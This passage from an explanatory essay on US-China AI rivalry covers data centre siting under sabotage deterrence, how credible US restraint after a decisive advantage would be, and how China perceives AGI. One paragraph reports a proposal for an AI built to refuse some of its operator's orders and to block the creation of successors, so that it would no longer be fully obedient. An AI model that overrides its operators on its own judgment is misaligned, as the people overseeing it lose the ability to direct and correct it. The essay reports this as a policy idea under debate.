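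If the United States is ahead, one part of this strategy, protecting its data centres, makes a Chinese attack less likely to succeed but does nothing about China's fear of what the American lead could bring. The other part, countermeasures against AI-enabled weapons, addresses that fear if both sides have them, because they limit how far a lead in AI can shift the balance of power. But the United States might not want China to have them.

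Analysts disagree about how and where to build data centres, depending on whether they think the threat of sabotage keeps the peace. The RAND paper that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Delaney suggests that people who want the threat to work should favour remote data centres, away from other critical infrastructure, so that a rival could sabotage them with fewer deaths and less risk of escalation.

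Patell and Guest examine whether the leader could instead convince its rivals that it would not use a DSA against them. They warn that any penalty for breaking such a promise might look trivial to an overwhelmingly powerful state, and that the people who made the promise might change their minds or leave office. They think the promise is hard to make credible if the rival is certain the United States will get a DSA, but easier if the rival is unsure. In the example above, cutting the chance that the United States would use its advantage from 50% to 20% would lower the danger from 22.5% to 9%.

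Delaney mentions that the United States could make the promise binding by building its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without that restriction. He thinks the United States may be unwilling to limit itself so strictly. Such an AI would also no longer be fully obedient, since it would have to refuse some of its operator's orders. A fully obedient AGI gives a rival no protection beyond the operator's promise.

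### What China seems to think

Rendall and colleagues say that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that people linked to the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. They note that American policy has also been inconsistent, because the government has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China under certain conditions.

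CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Delaney says influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, but it could also mean that China recognises the danger late, when it has fewer options and less time. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing and told officials to set up a channel for further talks.

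Chinese military researchers may not draw a sharp line between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest quote a study of how these researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The study found that they consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power.
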